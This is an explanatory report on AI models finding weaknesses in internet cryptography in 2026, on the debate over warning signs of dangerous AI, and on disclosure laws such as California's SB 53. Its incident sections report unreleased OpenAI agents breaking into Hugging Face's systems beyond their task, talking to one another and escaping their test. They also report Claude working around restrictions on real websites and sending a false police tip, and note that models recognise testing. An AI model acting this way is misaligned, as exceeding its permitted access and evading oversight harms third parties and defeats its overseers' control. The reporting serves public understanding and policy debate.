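Asking the model doesn't solve the problem. Mowshowitz reproduces a forecast in which Claude gave such an effort a 0.05 per cent chance of success within 40 days and called any estimate above 0.5 per cent "badly miscalibrated". In a later review of its errors, Claude listed as the worst its failure to consider what the question implied, since people seldom ask about something so unlikely unless it may already have happened.

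## What happened when AI models found weaknesses in internet encryption in 2026?

Companies test unreleased models partly to discover unknown abilities. In 2026, such tests at Anthropic and OpenAI revealed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The two companies worked separately, reported the weaknesses privately to the US government, and confirmed them publicly on 5 December. They have not disclosed which cryptographic methods are affected, how an attack would work, or exactly when they found the weaknesses.

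### From rumour to confirmation

A browser uses public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key with a website and to check that the site is genuine. The older methods include RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and elliptic-curve cryptography, which allows shorter keys and relies on a hard problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer could solve both problems, if one were built. Post-quantum cryptography relies on other problems that such a computer should be unable to solve. The main new standards use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

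On 27 October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, announced that it would disallow quantum-vulnerable cryptography after 2035, with federal milestones in 2030 and 2031, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*. This allowed about nine years for the change.

In late November, rumours spread that an AI had cracked RSA or something like it. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic published papers on a new theoretical attack on lattice problems, which underlie RSA's replacements but not RSA itself. A panel of outside cryptographers found that the attack would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The papers seemed to explain the rumours, and *NSA Says AI Labs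 Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that they appeared to end days of speculation about RSA. Radar had similarly calmed German suspicions about Enigma, though nothing suggests that Anthropic intended this effect.

On Wednesday 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. One reason it gave was that AI companies, which it did not name, had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the call to move faster. A cryptographer in Florida told Paoletto that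 such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare" (*Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*).

On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the discovery was new and valid, and that it concerned different algorithms from those in the lattice papers. The NCSC had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels (Martin, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, 2026). Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needed a quantum computer. The *Financial Times* reported the same day that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found the weaknesses (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026).

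The companies confirmed this on 5 December in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were not an immediate threat to the public.

### How long were the lags?

The companies date the discoveries only to "recent months". They say they reported them to the government "promptly", but outsiders cannot check how long this took without knowing the discovery dates. A company could prove the date later if it published a hash of its findings on the day of the discovery, but the joint statement does not mention a hash.

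The best clue to when the government knew comes from two anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters. According to Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), they said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. One said that Anthropic had been waiting since October and had lost nearly two months to the pause. Reuters published the story on 6 December, so the pause began around the second week of October, and the NSA was worried seven or eight weeks before it warned anyone publicly. The NSA may have asked for the pause as a precaution, before seeing a particular finding, or it may have known for some time before asking.

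For the public, three days passed between the first official notice and the companies' confirmation, or five days counting from 30 November, when The Information reported that OpenAI had paused potential breakthroughs in cryptography. Neither figure measures the belief lag well, because some engineers accepted the warning within hours and the confirmation gave doubters nothing new to check. Anyone with enough computing power can check the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but here people had to trust the agencies and the companies. Most did, and some believed much more than officials had told them.

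This account assumes that the AI models were the first to find the weaknesses. The companies say that the weaknesses "have always existed", and the security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about them. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but he was speaking for a British agency, which may not know everything the NSA knows. The NSA once kept an attack on ciphers secret for about twenty years, so outsiders can't rule out that it found these weaknesses before the AI models did, which would make t0 earlier.

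### Why mathematical flaws are hard to disclose

Security researchers usually handle a dangerous flaw through coordinated disclosure, which means telling defenders before the public. Whoever finds a flaw in a program reports it privately to the program's maker, who prepares a fix. They publish the fix on an agreed date, often withholding the details a little longer, and users install the update. The flaw has to stay secret only for weeks or months.

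Anthropic and OpenAI took the first step, but no single company can repair a weakness in the mathematics. Many products from different companies use the same method, and warning everyone who depends on it also warns attackers. The companies also have to replace the method, because a small correction won't fix it, and the software at both ends of every connection has to support the replacement.

Digital signatures are especially slow to change. A browser trusts a website because a company called a certificate authority has signed the site's certificate, and the browser keeps a list of the "root" keys of authorities it accepts. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that adding a new, secure root protects no one while the browser still accepts the old one, because an attacker who can forge the old signatures can still impersonate any site. Some equipment checks its own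 software using a method built into the hardware, and changing that method may require replacing a circuit board.

Hurst illustrates how long this takes with an earlier security upgrade. The White House budget office gave federal agencies until December 2009 to sign the records that direct internet users to their sites. Nearly seventeen years later, NIST's scans can still find federal domains without signatures.

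Even fully replacing an encryption method does not protect old messages sent with it. A spy who has recorded encrypted traffic can keep it until an attack becomes practical, and the NSA says adversaries are already collecting such traffic. A bank that repairs a flawed program, by contrast, at least stops attackers who haven't yet used the flaw.

Defenders therefore need years of warning, but a weakness of this kind may not stay secret that long. The companies found weaknesses separately, within a few months of each other. Their statement does not make clear whether they found the same ones. Either one company has already rediscovered what another found, or there is more than one weakness for other developers to find.

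### How people read an incomplete warning

The NSA's call for haste and the three agencies' reassurance could both be true, although they sounded contradictory. The NSA was addressing people who buy equipment that may run for decades, while the agencies' joint statement was about the present danger to everyone. News reports did not always distinguish between the two. The headline of Tangermann's article said that AI labs had broken major protocols, which the NSA had not said. On the same day, Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

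People who had been briefed, or might have been, also differed in how alarmed they sounded. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed and that "it's a big deal". He also advised assuming that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*). Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories. Whitehouse told the public not to worry about their bank accounts, because he expected only states to be able to exploit the discovery.

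The timing of the lattice papers made matters worse, because anyone who confused the two stories would have thought the NSA was telling the country to adopt the methods Anthropic had just weakened. On Thursday evening NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian thinks this referred only to the published lattice work. If so, NIST had still told the public nothing about the private findings.

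Bitcoin, whose owners use digital signatures to authorise payments, fell sharply after the warning as investors reacted without waiting for clarification. Geo News does not say how far it fell.

### Which algorithms?

Engineers began searching the NSA's wording for hints. The most influential attempt was by Filippo Valsorda, the cryptography engineer who had argued that privately known software flaws were no longer scarce. Within hours of the warning, he concluded in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". These include P-256, which much of the web uses.

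Valsorda noticed that the NSA had given operators a list of unapproved methods to look for. The list included all elliptic curves except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521, but did not include RSA. The agency allowed P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA as stopgaps. It also accepted "hybrid" connections, which combine an old method with a new one so that an attacker must break both. The NSA had previously opposed hybrids, and Valsorda took this change as a sign that the agency was in a hurry.

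Hurst read the same list with less confidence. The NSA's 2025 guidance already required P-384 or RSA of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect the same list with or without a new attack. This is a strong objection, because a list that is equally likely either way is not evidence of an attack. It does not apply to the hybrids, but they are evidence only that the NSA wanted people to move fast. The usual hybrid even includes one of the curves that Valsorda suspects.

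More evidence for Valsorda's conclusion arrived later. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They often call a method broken when an attack is faster than it should be, even if the attack is impractical. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter, reports that Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certificate authorities' P-256 keys on 15 March 2027. Dropping a common type of key is disruptive, so this is stronger evidence than a remark on social media. But Schneier's source and Google's engineers might have been relying partly on the same inference as Valsorda, in which case the three are not independent.

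| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models at both companies found weaknesses in the mathematics | Confirmed | The companies |
| The weaknesses affect cryptography now in use | Confirmed | US agencies, the NCSC and the companies |
| NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected | Confirmed | The companies |
| The weaknesses affect 256-bit elliptic curves | Speculation | Valsorda's inference and Schneier's unnamed source |
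| An attack would work without a quantum computer | Speculation | Valsorda's inference; Whitehouse declined to say |
| RSA is affected | Speculation | Prince advised people to assume so |
| What an attack would cost | Unknown | No published estimate |

### Deadlines brought forward

Whatever its faults, the warning led several organisations to change multi-year plans within days.

| Organisation | Earlier plan | Plan after the warning |
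|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, own systems | "Several years out" | First half of 2027, critical systems sooner |
| Cloudflare, full migration | 2029 | 2027 |
| NIST, end of the old methods | Disallowed after 2035 | A faster timetable, not yet published |
| NCSC, highest-priority British systems | End of 2030 | No change |

NIST promised the faster timetable only 37 days after publishing the old one. If the NSA knew about a weakness by mid-October, either it had not told NIST or NIST thought the original dates were still adequate.

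The British response was calmer, partly because the move to post-quantum encryption was further along than the alarm suggested. Whitehouse said that it already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and that most people will get the remaining protection through automatic updates. He wanted organisations to stop treating the existing deadlines as optional.

### Should the companies have revealed more?

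The companies do not say in their statement why they are withholding the details. The obvious reason is to give defenders time. An attacker could use a published method at once, while most organisations would need years to replace the algorithms it breaks. Most defenders also don't need the details, because the remedy is the same whichever old algorithm is weak. Hurst and Valsorda disagreed about the curves but gave nearly the same advice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

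Soghoian objects that uncertainty is itself harmful. He fears a rushed version of the work that organisations did before the year 2000, when they spent years planning and testing changes to how computers stored dates. Hurried changes to important systems can shut them down. He also argues that the public has to rely on the NSA because the cryptographers who could explain the danger are, as he understands it, sworn to secrecy. Many cryptographers distrust the agency because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. He wants the government to brief independent experts, let them talk publicly, and have NIST speak on its behalf.

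Anthropic had done something like this with its lattice papers. The outside panel saw the results before publication and could tell everyone how serious they were. Some people still panicked, but they could read an independent assessment. Nobody has published one for the other findings. The lattice case was easier, though, because the attack was too impractical to help a criminal.

Keeping the method secret is easier to justify than keeping the names of the algorithms secret. Operators who can't install post-quantum signatures this winter need a stopgap, and the NSA's two suggestions, P-384 and larger RSA keys, are both on Prince's list of things to distrust. Knowing the names would settle the choice. A rival developer could also use them to decide where to point its models, and in mathematics finding the right problem can take most of the effort. Cocks solved his in an evening once somebody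 had explained it to him. But the speculation has already pointed every rival at 256-bit curves. Official silence about the names now protects very little if the speculation is right, and operators may be replacing the wrong keys if it is wrong.

Secrecy about the findings has also led to proposals to restrict research. According to the Reuters sources, the NSA has proposed that it get a first look at significant code-breaking results from AI, and that people in the industry hold security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements. The restrictions would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

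Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research instead, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. One of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right and Chinese developers kept working, a pause of nearly two months could have used up more than half of the American lead in this field. The other source said the government might classify the work of some non-American cryptographers and forbid them to read it.

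## Would warning signs from frontier AI be recognised?

When the NSA warned about encryption, companies changed their plans within days. A sign that AI itself is becoming dangerous may come without an official announcement, leaving people to interpret it themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people would keep hesitating until it was too late. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.

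### The smoke-filled room

The argument is based on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke through a vent into a small room where students were filling out a questionnaire, and watched how the students responded.

| In the room | How often someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|
| One student alone | 75% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups |
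| One student with two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |

The other five groups did not report the smoke, even when it made them cough. If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, at least one would have done so 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.25³).

Yudkowsky attributes the result to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each student tries to seem calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm removes the embarrassment, even though it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming under a door. Yudkowsky could not remember leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. But everyone hears the alarm and knows that the others hear it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

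### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm for AI

He was replying to people who thought it was too early to work on AI safety. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who puts off the work until AGI is closer is relying on some future event to tell everyone that the time has come.
2. New technologies often seem decades away when they are only a few years off, even to the people who will build them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he produced one.
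3. The arrival date depends on what the leading team knows, but other people judge it by what they know themselves.
4. Researchers also judge it by how hard their work is with present tools. When Yudkowsky asked how long it takes before one graduate student can do in a week anything the whole field can do now, the commonest answer was five years.
5. People can explain away each milestone. Some had expected that a machine would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess did not require it.
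6. The signs will therefore stay open to dispute, and no event short of AGI itself will make it socially safe to act.

The fifth step is the strongest, because the people who explain a milestone away are often right. The first impressive task a machine masters is likely to be one whose difficulty people had badly overestimated. Honest observers will therefore discount many milestones, including some that matter.

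The second step is weaker. Wright's and Fermi's predictions are famous because they were wrong, and Yudkowsky admits that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right. His argument requires only that a near breakthrough and a distant one feel the same at the time. A reader of the essay compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. You always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the last one. The comparison fits a technology that depends on unpredictable breakthroughs, but less well when a measure such as METR's time horizon rises fairly steadily and outsiders can follow it.

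Yudkowsky also doubted that experts had thought about their forecasts at all. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, some estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 121 years. Others answered nearly the same question about every task, and their forecast gave the same chance within 44 years. Another reader pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for a series of single occupations, and may have pushed the final date back to be consistent. If so, the gap would be weaker evidence that the experts hadn't thought about their forecasts, though still not reassuring.

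He suggests that people who feel too uncertain to act test themselves by imagining that everyone shared their estimate of the date and agreed on what to do about it. If they would then act without hesitation, they were worried about other people's opinions and not about the date.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people too relaxed about danger, but doubts that they need an alarm to overcome that fear. Real fire alarms often don't have that effect. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the people sitting with actors stayed where they were. When alarms do work, it may be because they wake people up, because the noise is unbearable, or because students who stay inside will get in trouble with their university.

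She thinks concern usually builds through conversation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another goes to look, and each person who leaves makes it easier for the next to leave. In the 1970s a few biologists became worried about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Their concern spread despite opposition from colleagues, until scientists held a conference at Asilomar in California to discuss it. Several countries banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after an American scientific report in 1976, but smaller groups had raised the problem first.

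Grace also questions what the smoke experiment shows. The students who stayed told Latané and Darley that they had decided it was not a fire. They suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning and, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. In an earlier experiment, people reacted less to an emergency when others also knew about it, even if those others could not see them react. Embarrassment does not easily explain that result.

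Real bystanders may also behave better than the students did. Skeptoid, a podcast about popular myths, describes a study of real conflicts caught on video in which someone intervened about 90 per cent of the time, and more often when more people were around. But a fight is hard to mistake for something harmless, and the early signs of dangerous AI will probably be more ambiguous.

A commenter on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* objected that she had not refuted Yudkowsky, who would probably agree that alarms seldom occur naturally. The commenter thought their absence could itself be the problem, because people then have no way to know that everyone else is worried too. Grace's best answer is that people build alarms. Someone has to install the smoke detector and write the evacuation rule, and can do so long before any fire, when nobody is embarrassed to be cautious.

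### What has happened since 2017

Yudkowsky was right about milestones. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad as an example of an event that might have worked as an alarm if people had agreed on it beforehand. They had not, and when AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, people still did not generally agree that AGI was close.

People disagree about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed a large panel of AI experts in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, guessed that this would happen in 2050. Later in 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the model could qualify as AGI,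 according to Axios' *AI creators race to understand their creations*. Brockman had a commercial interest in saying so, but part of the disagreement is over definitions. The panel's definition requires AGI to outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

He was less accurate about opinion, which he expected to change little until very near the end. *Only 16% of Americans Think AI Will Help Society* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a Pew survey in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to train new models at all, and Mills notes that Sam Altman has praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development. None of these people waited for a single decisive event, so Grace's description of how concern spreads has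 proved more accurate.

But Yudkowsky's main worry was that people would act too late, and rising concern does not show that they will act in time. The concern may also be about something else. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in a May 2026 poll of American adults that 69 per cent expected AI to weaken the bonds between people, and 64 per cent thought it would undermine their sense of purpose. Someone can hold both views without knowing what the newest models can do.

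### Forecasts that missed

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they assigned to AI developments that later happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
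| Gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

An event with a probability of 2.3 per cent happens about once in 43 times, so the olympiad result proves little by itself. If the four outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 on the experts'. But they were not independent. Anyone who underestimated how fast language models would improve would have got all four wrong, so the forecasters probably made one large mistake rather than four separate ones.

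The forecasters underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram by 2024, and it cost $7.50. Across the 38 questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change. Many of the questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events, where expecting little change works well, but that approach failed for AI.

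The institute's newer panel also underestimated AI. In November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave AI a 20.4 per cent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030, and a 60 per cent chance by 2040. The seven problems, each with a million-dollar prize, include the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved a year after the report. The forecasts do not formally resolve until the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, accepts a proof, at least two years after its publication. Forecasters were therefore right to rule out 2027 almost completely, but there is still time for a decision before 2030.

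Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster on the panel, gave 40 per cent for 2030. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he says he was influenced most by a remark from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Early in 2025, Hassabis had said that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland had to decide whether this was a serious estimate or a sales pitch. Hassabis was only a few months too optimistic, although a rival company was the first to solve one, and it was probably not the problem he had in mind. Most of the panel seem to have either discounted his remark too much or never seen it, though it is usually sensible to discount what a chief executive says about his own industry.

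Forecasters can also fall behind because they do not know what already exists. The spring 2026 survey, which opened on 20 April, asked experts to predict the longest METR time horizon any AI would reach by the end of the year, measured at 80 per cent reliability instead of the usual 50. The best result then was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Mythos, close to the median prediction for the end of the year. METR's tests take at least a week or two, so Anthropic probably had the model before or soon after the survey opened.

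Not all forecasts were too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters surveyed about progress during 2025 were about right on test scores and overestimated how much the public would care about AI. However, they were forecasting a single year, which is easier than forecasting three.

### Who knows what current models can do?

Someone can be surprised by a result and accept it the same day, so a bad forecast is not a failure of recognition. Surveys about present-day AI are a better test of recognition, though most of them ask about expectations. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, compared American adults with Anthropic staff. It was published a month before the Riemann proof.

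| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less (people who use it at work) | 26% | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four fifths or more of their own job by 2030 | 5% of workers | over half |

Part of the gap is real, because AI is better at writing software than at most other jobs, and many people at Anthropic write software. The staff also have a financial interest in believing in their product. But they can use models that the public cannot, and the question about a Nobel-level discovery does not depend on anyone's job.

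Using AI does not seem to close the gap by itself. Rainie and Anderson found that 65 per cent of adults had used a language model in the past week, but according to MediaPost's *Growth Of Sophisticated AI Use By Consumers Lags* (2026), most users do not know what AI could do for them beyond basic search. The evidence is public, but somebody who asks a chatbot for recipes may never come across it, so for that person the disclosure lag can continue after newspapers have reported it.

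Experts are adjusting faster than the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

The evidence about officials is less direct. NIST's quick reversal on its encryption timetable suggests that at least one agency did not know, or had not absorbed, what AI models had found.

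### Two incidents in 2026

In mid-July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Mills says the models were unreleased. OpenAI was testing their safety and had asked them to solve a coding benchmark. Investigators later found that one agent had written, while working, that the attack was outside the scope of the task, and had then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

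The breach was public within about a week, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it strengthened security. Understanding the incident took longer. Axios reports that outside investigators had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents they described as "often-unreliable".

In the other, much less dramatic case, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most instances Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting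 this "unacceptable".

| | Hugging Face breach | False police tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Mid-July 2026 | July 2026 |
| Detection | Within about a week | After about two months |
| Public report | Within about a week | 9 October 2026 |
| Company's response | Slowed its most advanced training and improved security | Suspended live internet access for internal evaluations |

The public learned of the police tip 70 to 100 days after it was sent, depending on which day in July that was. Disbelief does not explain the delay, because it seems that nobody looked at the right records. German naval officers, by contrast, examined signs of codebreaking and attributed them to other causes. The police did receive the tip but marked it as spam, which was reasonable for a false tip that gave no hint of who or what wrote it.

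Haiku 4.5 was also a small model that the public had been able to use since 2025. Anthropic had overlooked something the model did, not a hidden ability, and a developer can do that even with a model it understands well. After the Hugging Face breach, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, concluded more broadly that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a model can do harm during training or internal tests.

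### When do incidents change policy?

Political scientists call a sudden, harmful event that draws attention to a problem a focusing event. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that such events seldom change policy by themselves. They matter when somebody has a workable proposal ready and the event either confirms an existing worry or is one of several similar events close together. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) added the condition that the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time, which makes it harder for officials to play it down.

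The standard example is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989. Congress had argued for more than a decade about liability for oil spills, and passed a law 17 months after the accident. This counts somewhat against what Yudkowsky calls the law of continued failure, his view that an institution which has ignored clear problems will not start behaving sensibly after the next one. Congress acted after years of failure, but it already had proposals to work from. Birkland found that hurricanes changed policy less, because few organised groups were pressing for measures to prevent the damage.

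By these standards, the Hugging Face breach was a fairly good focusing event. It was sudden, quickly became public and confirmed an existing fear, although its victim was a technology company that many voters have never heard of. The police tip was a poor focusing event, because it did little harm and Anthropic knew about it before anyone outside the company did.

The Riemann proof revealed far more about what AI can do than the police tip did, but it was not a focusing event because it hurt nobody. An accident involving a mediocre model could easily do more to change the law than the best evidence of a dangerous ability. Yudkowsky predicted something like this when he wrote that any general panic about AI would come at the wrong time and focus on relatively trivial dangers.

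### Thresholds and false alarms

Two historical cases give some support to Grace's suggestion of writing the rule before the emergency. The US Air Force had fixed its alert threshold for radioactive filters by the end of August 1949, so no officer had to risk his reputation by suggesting that the Soviet Union had a bomb. Maertens had no such rule for Enigma. He judged each suspicious case after it happened and could always find another explanation. The two cases are not a controlled comparison, but they are consistent with the smoke experiment, in which people had to decide on the spot whether to look frightened.

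AI companies have written rules of this kind. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, requires stronger safeguards once a model has certain dangerous abilities. In May 2025 the company applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold concerning chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Without the rule, Anthropic could have treated the same uncertainty as a reason to delay the safeguards. But Anthropic wrote the rule, judged whether it applied to the model, and can revise it.

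Thresholds also depend on tests, and testing is getting harder. Some outside testers told Axios that they now get days with a model before its release, down from weeks. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so testers can't be sure that the models would behave the same way outside the test. The best models also score so highly on routine cybersecurity tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them. One company that was asked for a harder version calculated that it would need to buy secret software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Developers give testers access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side", according to Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher.

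A threshold can be badly chosen even when the test is good. If governments had agreed in 2022 to treat an olympiad gold medal as proof of AGI, many people would rightly have disputed that conclusion when AI reached gold-medal level in 2025. A threshold is easier to defend if it triggers a limited step, such as another test or a report to an outside body, because nobody has to agree on how close AGI is.

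Too many alarms can be as harmful as none. Grace recalls fleeing an Oxford dormitory so often in a short period that by the last alarm she was hardly worried about fire. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of warnings had been false. AI companies could cause the same problem if they publicised every minor misstep by a model as a warning of catastrophe.

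The Air Force's detection network had 111 false alerts before the Soviet test, and its staff still followed up the 112th. Following up an alert only meant sending up more aircraft and analysing more samples, and the President did not hear about the 112th until the evidence was much stronger. A developer could treat something like the Philadelphia tip in the same way, by checking its records within days for similar actions and informing the police, without announcing a crisis.

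## Do disclosure rules tell authorities about AI capabilities in time?

A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in an unreleased model often has no clear legal duty to tell anyone straight away. Most AI disclosure rules apply when a company releases a model, when something goes badly wrong, or when a periodic report is due. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the encryption weaknesses their models had found, but neither California's nor New York's law clearly required it. California's law is in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has been able to enforce its rules since August 2026, while the US federal government still relies on voluntary agreements.

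### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

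When a developer deploys a new model, it must publish a report with basic facts such as the release date and the intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without proper human supervision, or escaping control. The law defines deploying as making a model available to outsiders, so a developer need not publish this report for a model it keeps internal.

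Under a separate rule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if the developer tells the office in writing. The office's web page on the law, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, links to a secure portal for submitting them.

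A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law lists four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
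- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Under this definition, OpenAI may not have had to report the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate and got onto the internet together. Still, nobody is known to have been hurt, there is no sign of a billion dollars in damage, and breaking out of a test does not necessarily count as deceiving the developer.

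The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police falls well outside the definition. Even if it had qualified, the 15 days would have started only when Anthropic noticed the tip, so the deadline would not have shortened the two months that passed before then.

The public learns very little from these reports, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the office must send the governor and legislature an annual report with anonymised information about incidents, but this report need not cover the summaries. The office may also pass incident reports to the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries, which only staff with a "specific need to know" may read. A company could therefore describe a worrying internal model to California without the federal government finding out.

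### New York and the European Union

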